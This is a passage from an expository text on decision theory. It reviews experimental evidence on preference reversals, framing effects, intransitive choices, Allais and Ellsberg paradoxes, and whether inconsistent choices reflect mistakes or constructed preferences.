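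Markets seem to weaken preference reversals more than money does. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared people who made decisions alone with people who traded in markets, and tested the influence of payment, repetition and feedback. Collins and James cite the study as one that made reversals less frequent. In other experiments with auctions, opening prices produced the usual reversals, but the sums involved were significantly smaller by the closing prices. This could mean experience helps people discover what a bet is worth to them. But an auction also shows them what others will pay, so they may just be moving toward the market price.

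### Lives saved and lives lost

Choosing and pricing are at least different tasks. Tversky and Kahneman found a reversal in 1981 when people made the same choice twice over in different words. In their disease problem, the United States expects an outbreak to kill 600 people, and officials must choose between two programs. One group of people read about lives saved, and another group read about deaths. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, gives the wording and the approximate results:

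| Version | Certain program | Risky program | Share choosing the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that no one is | about 70% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | about 20% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two versions offer the same certain program and the same risky one. Someone may reasonably prefer either program, but her preference shouldn't depend on whether the results are described as lives saved or as deaths.

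Each person read only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But Tversky and Kahneman assigned people to the versions at random, so the two groups should have been much alike. If 70 percent of people choose the certain program in one version and only 20 percent in the other, at least half of them would choose differently depending on the version they read.

Later researchers have usually found a smaller effect. In 2014, 36 teams ran the experiment as part of a project to check well-known results in psychology. Their combined estimate was clearly above zero and probably 53 to 67 percent as large as the original.

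During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could ask the question of people who had been hearing about such decisions for months. In the autumn of 2020, Gaines gave 1,000 Americans a version about reopening a state's economy. The wording changed the share choosing the certain option by only about 5 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. He suggests that people may be less sensitive to wording when a decision seems real and important to them. His data give this idea little support, because respondents who had lost a friend, relative or co-worker to the disease showed a larger gap, of about 20 points, though there were too few of them to be sure. He had also changed the lives-saved version to mention the total of 600 in both options, which made the options easier to compare.

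Gaines's failure to replicate the effect looks like an exception. He compares his result with 11 others from the same year, most of which found an effect at least as large as the 36 teams did, though none found one as large as the original. FORRT's online record of replications, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, also includes a study by Otterbring and colleagues that found the effect for both real and imaginary diseases.

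The psychologist David Mandel raised a more basic objection, that the two versions do not mean the same thing. People often use a number to mean "at least" that number. If "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be, the certain program might save more than 200, while the risky one saves 200 on average, so the certain program is better on average. If "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will, the certain program is worse on average. A person who read the sentences this way could consistently choose the certain program in the first version and the risky one in the second.

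Mandel reported that the effect disappeared or became much weaker when he made the wording precise. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment in *Exactly* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, and concluded that the effect survives precise wording. Mandel's reading may still explain some people's answers, though probably not most, just as other readings of "and" may explain some of the answers about Linda.

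### The value of 200,000 birds

Economists have found that people also ignore differences that should matter, unlike the difference between the two versions of the disease problem. Governments and courts sometimes put a price on environmental damage by surveying people about how much they would pay to prevent it. In 1992, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

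These amounts don't violate the axioms of expected utility, because a person's utility for saving birds could rise steeply up to 2,000 and then almost level off. But anyone with this utility would value the first 2,000 birds at $80 and the next 198,000 at $8 in total, which few people would endorse if asked. Kahneman and his colleagues proposed instead that people imagine a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and express the strength of their feeling in dollars, so the number of birds has little effect on the amount.

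Defenders of these surveys blamed this one's design. Its questionnaire also described the birds as much less than 1 percent of the population, less than 1 percent, or about 2 percent, so all three losses may have sounded small. People filled it in at shopping malls, where they may not have thought hard about their answers. In 1993, a US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow recommended interviewing people face to face and asking how they would vote on a program with a stated cost, and advised against relying on a survey if people's answers did not vary with the size of the benefit. Richard Carson reviewed the evidence in 1997 and found that people offered more money for larger benefits in most of the studies that tested this.

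This shows that complete insensitivity is avoidable, but offering somewhat more for a much larger benefit is a low standard. A stricter standard is that the values people give to the parts should add up to the value they give to the whole. Suppose someone would pay one sum to clean up a lake, and another to clean up a second lake once the first is clean. Apart from the small effect of having already spent some money, the two sums should add up to what she would pay to clean up both at once. In 2015, Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train applied this test to a survey about rivers and lakes in which people had offered more for larger improvements. The amounts for the successive parts added up to about three times the amount for the whole. Better surveys seem to make people's valuations respond to quantity without making them consistent.

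### Preferences that run in a circle

A preference reversal can look like a circle of preferences even when the person's choices are transitive. Suppose a student chooses a safer bet over a long shot but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If his prices express his preferences, they form a circle, because he values the long shot as much as $6, prefers $6 to $4, values $4 as much as the safer bet, and prefers the safer bet to the long shot. But if he uses one method to set prices and another to choose, his choices alone may be transitive.

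Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had already looked for circles in choices alone. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave each prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the chances of neighboring gambles looked nearly the same. Tversky expected that some people would ignore these small differences and choose the larger prize, taking A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But the difference in chances between A and E is easy to see, and he expected the same people to choose E over A. An employer's preferences could be circular in the same way if he chose the more intelligent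 of two applicants when their IQs differed by at least three points, and the more experienced one otherwise.

Tversky tested 18 Harvard students briefly and kept the eight who seemed to choose like this. Over five weeks, each of them compared every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose A over B in 75 percent of trials, B over C in 85 percent, C over D in 80 percent and D over E in 85 percent, but chose E over A in 85 percent. Six of the eight produced a circle of this kind, and Tversky counted five of the circles as statistically significant. One student described the rule he had followed, which was the one Tversky had expected, but when asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so.

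The experiment showed that circles can occur, and Tversky claimed no more than that. He had designed the gambles to produce circles and picked the students most likely to show them. In a short test of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the differences in the chances of winning.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that even Tversky's circles may not be what they seem. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always chooses the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught:

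| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni center | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni center |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni center | library |

The professor would choose the alumni center over the library on two days out of three, the library over the coffee shop on two out of three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center on two out of three. Her preferences are transitive on each day, but her majority choices form a cycle. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time, so he would have counted the professor as intransitive.

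Regenwetter and colleagues propose a different test. Suppose that a person always has a transitive ranking, though it may change from one occasion to the next. Let P(x, y) be the probability that she chooses x over y. If P(x, y) and P(y, z) add up to more than 1, then on some occasions she must rank x over y and y over z at once. The probability of this is at least the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. On all those occasions she also ranks x over z, so

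P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The professor passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses x over y 90 percent of the time, y over z 90 percent of the time, and x over z only 70 percent of the time fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce this second person's choices, even though he looks more consistent than the professor and his majority choices don't form a cycle.

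Tversky's student also fails this test. He chose A over D in 45 percent of trials, D over E in 85 percent and A over E in 15 percent. Adding the first two proportions and subtracting the third gives 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But with only 20 trials for each pair, a person with transitive preferences could exceed the limit by chance, and special statistical methods are needed to calculate how likely that is. Tversky did not have these methods for his test of majority choices. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed his data in 1985, only one of his circles remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of this correction.

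They then applied their own test to 107 sets of choices from other studies, each combining many people's answers. Twelve sets exceeded the limit, four of them significantly. If everyone's preferences had been transitive, chance alone would be expected to produce up to about five significant results.

The test can show that some preferences are intransitive, but a group can pass it even if everyone's preferences are intransitive. Suppose half the people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Each option then wins half the time against each of the others, so the group passes, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1.

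Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticizes the assumption that a person draws a ranking at random for every choice. He prefers to assume that people have stable preferences but make occasional errors, whose frequency researchers can estimate by asking the same question more than once. Like Regenwetter and colleagues, though, he finds few people who choose as Tversky's students did. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and find that many people's majority choices form the predicted circles. This conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to, because it relies on majority choices, the measure that the professor example calls into question.

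Different gambles may produce circles more reliably. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- X pays $2, $4 or $9.
- Y pays $1, $6 or $8.
- Z pays $3, $5 or $7.

Lotteries X, Y and Z each have an expected value of $5. If you draw a prize from each of two lotteries, X beats Y in five of the nine possible combinations, Y beats Z in five, and Z beats X in five. Anyone who always chooses the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle. For some sets of lotteries, a cycle like this was the most common pattern of choices, and they concluded that changing but transitive preferences could not account for it.

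It seems that people can have intransitive preferences but rarely do unless someone has designed the options to produce them. People much more often choose differently when they face the same pair again. The professor had a good reason to do so, because she was in a different place each day. Tversky's students had no obvious reason to prefer a gamble in one trial and reject it a few minutes later. Such changes are compatible with transitivity, but not with having a single ranking of all acts.

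### Contradictions between purchases

Since researchers designed many of these gambles to catch people out, they say little about how consistent people are in general. Economists have a method for measuring this that works with ordinary purchases. Suppose Gina has $20 a week to spend on coffee and tea:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Gina buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
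| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 8 coffees, 4 teas | $13 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 9 teas | $16 |

In the first week she could have bought the second week's basket and had $7 left over, so her choice suggests that she prefers the first basket. In the second week she could have bought the first basket and had $4 left over, so that choice suggests she prefers the second. If her tastes did not change and she always likes having more, no utility function can explain both purchases.

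With more than two purchases, a person can also contradict herself through a longer chain, choosing a first basket over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's purchases contain neither kind of contradiction, some utility function explains all of them. So economists can test whether someone is maximizing utility without knowing what she likes.

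But the test gives only a yes or a no, and a single careless purchase is enough to fail it. In 1972 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly a person fails. It counts a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the other basket was cheaper by a certain margin. For a number e from 0 to 1, Gina's choice of one basket counts as evidence that she prefers it to another only if

e × (what she spent) ≥ (what the other basket would have cost).

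When e is 1, both of Gina's choices count and they contradict each other. When e falls just below 0.8, e × $20 is less than $16, so her choice in the second week no longer counts and nothing contradicts her choice in the first week, which still does. Afriat's efficiency index is the value of e at which the last contradiction disappears, which for Gina is 0.8. A person whose choices never conflict scores 1.

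Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used this index in an experiment with 1,182 adults in the Netherlands, recruited from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. Each person made 25 choices online, dividing a budget between two accounts whose prices varied from one choice to the next. The experiment paid each person for one of the 25 choices, drawn at random. The computer picked one of that choice's two accounts with equal probability, and the person received 25 euro cents for each point in it.

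The average score was 0.881, so one would have to shrink a typical person's budgets by about 12 percent to remove every contradiction. In an earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though they made 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, people with higher incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than people with lower incomes, and people with more education scored 2.6 points higher than people with less. Men scored 2.4 points higher than women, and the young scored 5.1 points higher than the old. These differences are small compared with the gap between the average score and 1.

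An average of 0.881 suggests that most people's choices come fairly close to fitting some utility function. But this standard is easier to meet than Savage's. A person can score 1 and still violate the sure-thing principle, as many people do in problems devised by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg. A person can also score 1 by making the same mistake every time. Choi and colleagues give the example of someone who puts everything into the same account whatever the prices, as 29 participants nearly always did.

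To catch mistakes like this, Choi and colleagues used the fact that both accounts were equally likely to pay. Suppose a budget buys 100 points in the first account or 50 in the second, and Hugo takes 20 in the first and 40 in the second. Taking 40 in the first and 20 in the second would have given him the same chances of the same payments for only 80 percent of the budget. Whatever his attitude to risk, he has wasted money by buying more of the expensive account. The researchers therefore added a mirror image of each choice to each person's data, with the two accounts and their prices swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733, which means that people's choices looked clearly less consistent on average by this stricter test.

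A particular score is also hard to interpret. Economists often describe a score of 0.8 as wasting 20 percent of one's income. If Gina really prefers the first basket, she did waste $4 of the $20 she spent in the second week, because she could have bought that basket for $16. But if she really prefers the second basket, she wasted $7 in the first week, and if her tastes changed between the two weeks, she wasted nothing. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions the usual interpretation for other reasons. He also shows that a person with less stable preferences can score higher than someone with more stable ones, so the index may not rank people correctly.

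Still, the index seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment. Choi and colleagues compared the score of the person who managed each household's finances with the household's wealth, excluding pensions. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. The main analysis covered 517 households, and controlling for income in earlier years hardly changed the relationship. This result would be surprising if the contradictions were only accidental clicks, but it doesn't show that consistency makes people richer, since patient or careful people may both save more and take more trouble over an online experiment.

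## Which of these inconsistencies come from failing to see what follows?

A person whose choices violate an axiom may not have noticed the violation, may have noticed it and concluded that the axiom is wrong, or may have made a random slip that she wouldn't repeat. Only the first explanation involves a failure of logical omniscience. Someone can know every consequence of her preferences and still reject an axiom. Attempts to tell these explanations apart often start from two famous challenges to Savage's sure-thing principle.

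### Allais's lotteries

At a symposium in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make some imaginary choices between lotteries. In a common version of the problem, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the four lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
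| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Lottery A guarantees $1 million, while B carries a small risk of getting nothing. C and D will both most likely pay nothing, but D offers a much larger prize than C at almost the same odds. Many people choose A over B and D over C. But Weber points out in *Effects of Losses and Event Splitting on the Allais Paradox* that C and D are just A and B without a common 89 percent chance of $1 million. According to expected utility theory, this common part should not affect anyone's preference.

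No assignment of utilities fits both choices. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B means that

u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1), so 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5).

Choosing D over C means that 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1), which contradicts this.

Savage himself chose A and D. He then arranged the lotteries by ticket number, as in the table, saw that tickets 12 to 100 were irrelevant to both choices, and switched from D to C. He thought he had "corrected an error", although he granted that in one important sense a subjective preference can't be wrong.

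Allais saw no error in these choices. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, and she may regret this far more than drawing ticket 1 after choosing D, when she would probably have won nothing anyway. Savage's advice about the picnic, to describe consequences more finely, could reconcile her choices with the axiom. If "nothing, after turning down a certain million" is a different consequence from "nothing", then A and B no longer differ in the same way as C and D. However, the same defense could excuse almost any pair of choices if the consequences were described finely enough, and the axiom would then rule out very little.

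### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published a similar problem in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 if it wins:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

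Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on "black or yellow" to the bet on "red or yellow". These bets have the same structure as the four bets on a race between three horses. Preferring red to black implies a higher credence in red than in black, and the second preference implies the reverse.

People who choose this way can easily explain why. They know the chance of winning is one in three for the bet on red and two in three for the bet on "black or yellow", but they don't know the chances for the other two bets. Someone who gives this explanation need not have overlooked anything about the urn.

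Zappia concludes from Savage's private letters that Savage never denied, even to his ally de Finetti, that he deliberately violated his axioms when he considered Ellsberg's urns. He would consider revising the axioms only if his critics produced a formally detailed alternative, which they could not yet do. Savage therefore treated one violation of his own sure-thing principle as a mistake, but never said the same of his choices about Ellsberg's urns.

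### Showing people the conflict

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react to Allais's problem as Savage had. They gave 29 people a version of it. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's position. When everyone chose again, violating the principle was still the most common pattern, though the sample was small and the choices were imaginary.

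Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the experiment with 147 people, who received real money for one of their choices. At first, 60 people violated the principle, split fairly evenly between the pattern Allais defended and its opposite. After reading the arguments, 61 violated it, of whom 50 followed Allais's pattern and 11 the opposite one.

Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it, and Allais's argument moved 31 of the 87 who read it to his pattern. Savage's success rate was significantly higher, whereas the two rates should have been equal if people had only wanted to please the experimenters. Half of the people Savage's argument persuaded had started with the pattern opposite to Allais's, which nobody seems to have defended. This is what one would expect if the opposite pattern is usually a slip, while Allais's is often one people can endorse after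 thinking about it. However, the experiment somewhat favored Allais's pattern, because no one read an argument for the opposite one.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead asked people about the axioms first. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and showed them abstract rules in which colored circles stood for lotteries. The rule for transitivity, for example, was that if a person chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for her. For each rule, people decided whether to have the experimenters apply it or to choose for themselves, knowing that their decision could affect their payment.

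They then made 33 choices between actual lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations. Finally, a computer showed them each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would choose C over A for someone who chose A over B and B over C. If people were accepting rules just to be agreeable or to save effort, they should have accepted these too. Between 82 and 90 percent accepted each real axiom, but only 5 to 15 percent accepted each opposite. Accepting an axiom did not help people obey it. Those who accepted one violated it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did not accept it, a difference that could be due to chance.

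The table shows how people responded to the conflicts. (The percentages leave out a few cases in which people did something else.)

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
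| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Consistency requires a person to make the same choice whenever she faces the same pair of options. Independence is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for lotteries with known probabilities. It says that mixing the same third lottery into two others should not change which of the two she prefers. Dominance requires her to choose a lottery that gives a better chance of exceeding any given amount of money.

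When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a real axiom, they usually changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore regard many of the original choices as mistakes by the person's own standards, but they warn against concluding that all violations are mistakes.

### What a change of mind proves

People who change their answers may be deferring to the experimenters. The opposite rules, which hardly anyone would defend, give a rough measure of this tendency. People changed their choices to fit them in 20 percent of conflicts. The few people who had accepted these rules may have been unusually confused or compliant. But people changed their choices to fit transitivity and consistency so much more often that deference is unlikely to explain those results.

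The evidence about independence is much weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment online with 500 people, who were three times as likely to accept independence as its opposite. But after seeing a conflict, they changed their choices to fit independence 31 percent of the time, and to fit its opposite just as often. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If people changed their choices because they saw a consequence they had missed, we might expect the more reflective people to side with independence more often.

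Doing nothing about a conflict is just as hard to interpret. People did nothing about 49 percent of their conflicts with dominance, although dominance was the most popular axiom and violating it means accepting worse chances of winning money. It seems unlikely that they had good reasons. They may not have understood the explanation, or may not have wanted to make the effort. People did nothing about 31 percent of conflicts at their first opportunity and 40 percent at their last, a difference that could reflect fatigue or chance.

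*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises two further objections to the design. Abstract rules may make axioms look more attractive than they are, because colored circles don't remind a person of the regret she might feel. Also, only people who had accepted an axiom had a chance to reconsider their violations of it, so the results leave out those who were skeptical from the start. In a modified version of the experiment, acceptance rates varied much more between axioms, and the paper concludes that the concerns about bias are justified.

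Even a sincere change of mind doesn't reveal what a person preferred all along. The sure-thing principle implies that Savage could not keep both A and D, but he could have satisfied it by switching from A to B instead of from D to C, so after seeing the conflict he still had to decide how to resolve it. In Osnabrück, reading Allais's argument led 31 people to abandon choices that had satisfied the principle. They had no inconsistency to correct, and changed their choices because they had found a consideration that mattered to them.

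### Reasoning case by case

Researchers can also study missed consequences by changing how much reasoning a problem requires. Savage's businessman, for example, had to imagine each election result separately and notice that he would buy the property either way.

Tversky and Eldar Shafir's 1992 paper *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* gives examples of people who don't do this. Students imagined that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap vacation in Hawaii, decline it, or pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days. Among those who read that they had passed, 54 percent bought the vacation, as did 57 percent of those who read that they had failed. But among those who read that they would not learn the result until the offer had expired, only 32 percent bought it and 61 percent paid to wait.

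Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that a student who passes has a reason to celebrate and one who fails has a reason to console herself, but one who doesn't know the result has no clear reason to go. She could reason that she will want the vacation in either case, but people are often reluctant to think this through. Each student read only one version, so the percentages do not show that any particular student would have bought the vacation in both cases. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues replicated this result in 2021, but not a similar one about whether people would play a gamble twice.

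In 2019, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa tested whether uncertainty itself makes this kind of reasoning harder. They used a problem about buying a company. Suppose that a company is worth either $40 or $100 to its owner, with equal probability, and half as much again to a buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that is at least as high. The buyer does not know the value and has to make a single offer:

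| Offer | If the company is worth $40 | If it is worth $100 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | gains $20 | no sale | $10 |
| $100 | loses $40 | gains $50 | $5 |

The best offer is $40, but a buyer who thinks only about the company's average value to her, $105, may offer too much. In the version without uncertainty, there are two companies, one of each value, and the buyer makes the same offer to both owners. She gains $20 in total by offering $40 and $10 by offering $100. The arithmetic is almost the same, but Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found that people chose the best offer significantly more often with two real companies than with one company that had two possible values. So people who can do the calculation sometimes still fail to work out a consequence because they have to reason about cases that may not happen.

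### Lotteries without risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) removed the uncertainty from a different kind of problem. He showed people descriptions of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes containing $25 each and 10 containing nothing. In a lottery, the computer opens one box at random and pays its contents, so this example gives a 90 percent chance of $25. In what Oprea calls the lottery's "mirror", the computer opens all the boxes and pays the total divided by 100. Here the mirror always pays $22.50, so a person who values it at any other amount is making a mistake.

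People tend to value a high chance of winning at less than its average payout and a low chance at more. With losses, the pattern reverses. They also tend to turn down gambles with an equal chance of winning or losing unless the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. These findings inspired Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory, which holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, and care more about losses than about gains.

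Oprea found the same patterns when people valued mirrors, which had no probabilities to misjudge. In the main experiment, 184 people valued both lotteries and mirrors, and their errors about high and low chances were roughly as large for mirrors as for lotteries. People who deviated more from the average payment when valuing lotteries also tended to deviate more when valuing mirrors. Oprea concludes that apparent tastes for or against risk are largely mistakes people make because the options are hard to evaluate.

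This matters for Allais's problem because prospect theory explains his pattern by how people weigh probabilities. The step from 99 percent to certainty seems larger to them than the step from 10 to 11 percent. If this weighting is a mistake, some of the choices Allais defended may be mistakes too. But Oprea's experiment did not include those choices, and a person can give Allais's reasons without miscalculating anything.

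Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalyzed the data in 2025, in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*. They found that 75 percent of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and argued that these people were confused about how the mirrors paid. These participants also chose plainly inferior options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Among the other 25 percent, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct or nearly correct, but that of the lotteries still showed the usual pattern.

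Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train people, not test them, and that people made far fewer errors as they went along. He also objected to using the median. Even among people who answered every question correctly, the average valuation of each mirror differed from its true value in the direction prospect theory predicts. About 75 percent of the errors went in that direction, and people's errors on mirrors were still correlated with their errors on lotteries.

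Both sides can be right about the data, since a group's median can be correct while a minority makes large errors in one direction. But the direction of those errors is less informative than it seems, because someone who picked an amount between $0 and $25 at random would, on average, undervalue a mirror worth $22.50 and overvalue one worth $2.50. Noise pulls estimates of probability toward the middle in the same way in the sampling models. The correlation might also arise because some people are careless in both tasks. Oprea's study therefore shows that errors can look like attitudes to risk, and probably contribute to them. It doesn't show that errors explain most of what careful people do, because the typical careful participant valued the mirrors correctly and still departed from the average payment when valuing lotteries.

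### Which implications does a person miss?

*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2022) proposes a way to tell from a person's bets whether she sees that one statement implies another. The bets are tickets that pay if at least one statement on a list is true. Suppose a ticket pays $100 and its list has one statement, "Linda is a bank teller." Adding "Linda is a feminist bank teller" to the list can't make the ticket pay in any new case. A person who sees this will value the two tickets equally, and a person who doesn't will pay more for the one with the longer list.

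The test can distinguish between people who seem to make the same mistake. Suppose that Iris and Jonas both value a $100 ticket on "feminist" at $50, on "feminist bank teller" at $25 and on "bank teller" at $12.50. Both commit the conjunction fallacy. Iris takes "feminist" to mean a feminist who isn't a bank teller, and "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Jonas understands that feminist bank tellers are feminists but somehow fails to see that they are bank tellers. Their prices for the longer lists differ:

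| Ticket pays $100 if either statement is true | Iris | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| "Feminist" or "feminist bank teller" | $75 | $50 |
| "Bank teller" or "feminist bank teller" | $37.50 | $37.50 |

Iris adds the prices of the separate tickets in both rows because, on her reading, no two of the statements can be true together. Jonas adds them only in the second row. In the first row he pays no more than he would for "feminist" alone, which shows that he sees this implication.

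Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that an experimenter who observes only bets on one statement at a time can never rule out that the person is a perfect logician whose degrees of belief don't behave like probabilities. The original Linda experiments asked about single statements, so on this view they show that people's answers are incoherent but not that people miss the implication.

A person can fail the test without making a logical mistake. Iris fails it because of how she reads the words. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin give a similar example about whether water above 150 degrees is boiling, which depends on the air pressure and the temperature scale. They offer further methods for separating a mistaken picture of the world from bad reasoning. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires a person to value two tickets exactly equally, and real valuations vary from one occasion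 to the next. An experimenter would have to repeat the questions many times to tell a missed implication from noise.

Their model also helps classify Ellsberg's problem. Suppose Kate values a $100 ticket on red at $33, tickets on black and on yellow at $25 each, and a ticket that pays if either "black" or "yellow" is true at $67. In the model, a person values a ticket by the total probability of the states in which she thinks it pays, even if some of those states are logically impossible. The ticket on both colors pays only in states where one of the single tickets does, so it can't be worth more than $50 to her. Missed implications therefore can't explain Kate's prices, but a dislike of unknown chances easily can.

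### Sorting the effects

Researchers don't agree on a single test for mistaken choices. Sprenger (2026) distinguishes between people who misunderstand their options and people who understand them but fail to choose the best one, and considers the second problem harder to diagnose. The classifications in this table therefore differ in how secure they are:

| Effect | Most likely explanation | How firm is this? |
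|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Missed implication, with some noise and misreading | Moderate: it persists under many wordings, but few studies separate the causes |
| Estimates of parts that add up to more than the whole | Mostly noise | Moderate: noise predicts which laws of probability people break, but not all unpacking effects |
| Preference reversals between choices and prices | Unnoticed conflict between two methods | Fairly firm: random slips can't produce the results, and most of the students interviewed changed an answer |
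| Different answers about lives saved and lives lost | Missed equivalence | Weak: people usually see one version, and some may read the numbers differently |
| Circular choices | Mostly noise or changing preferences | Fairly firm, except for gambles designed to produce circles |
| Valuing high and low chances inconsistently | Partly error, partly attitude to risk | Weak: the dispute over Oprea's data continues |
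| Allais's choices | Considered rejection for some people, error for others | Firm that both occur, weak on how common each is |
| Ellsberg's choices | Considered rejection | Moderate: people have a clear reason, but the revision experiments concern other choices |

People's reactions to seeing a conflict can't settle these classifications by themselves. Most students preferred the invalid argument about Linda to the valid one, so they resisted the valid argument more often than people in Osnabrück resisted Savage's. Yet it would be odd to say that these students had considered a law of probability and rejected it. The cases differ because we can describe a reasonable person who dislikes unknown chances or fears regret, but nobody has described how Linda could be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller.

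## Do people look up their preferences or make them up?

People can overlook what follows from their preferences only if they already have preferences. When Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose a safer bet over a long shot but asked a higher price for the long shot, each student may have had a settled preference and misreported it in one of the two answers. Or the student may have had no preference until someone asked, and then formed one when choosing and a different one when naming a price.

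In 1990, Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires to describe three views of people's values. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". On the first view, people have values and report them with some error, as they would their body temperature. On the second, they know their values by heart, like the multiplication table. On the third, they may have no value for a thing until a question leads them to form one. Tversky and Thaler thought that the evidence on preference reversals fitted the third view best.

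### Constructed and discovered preferences

In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) concluded from two decades of research that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. He asked in what sense preferences exist at all if equivalent questions produce different rankings of the same options.

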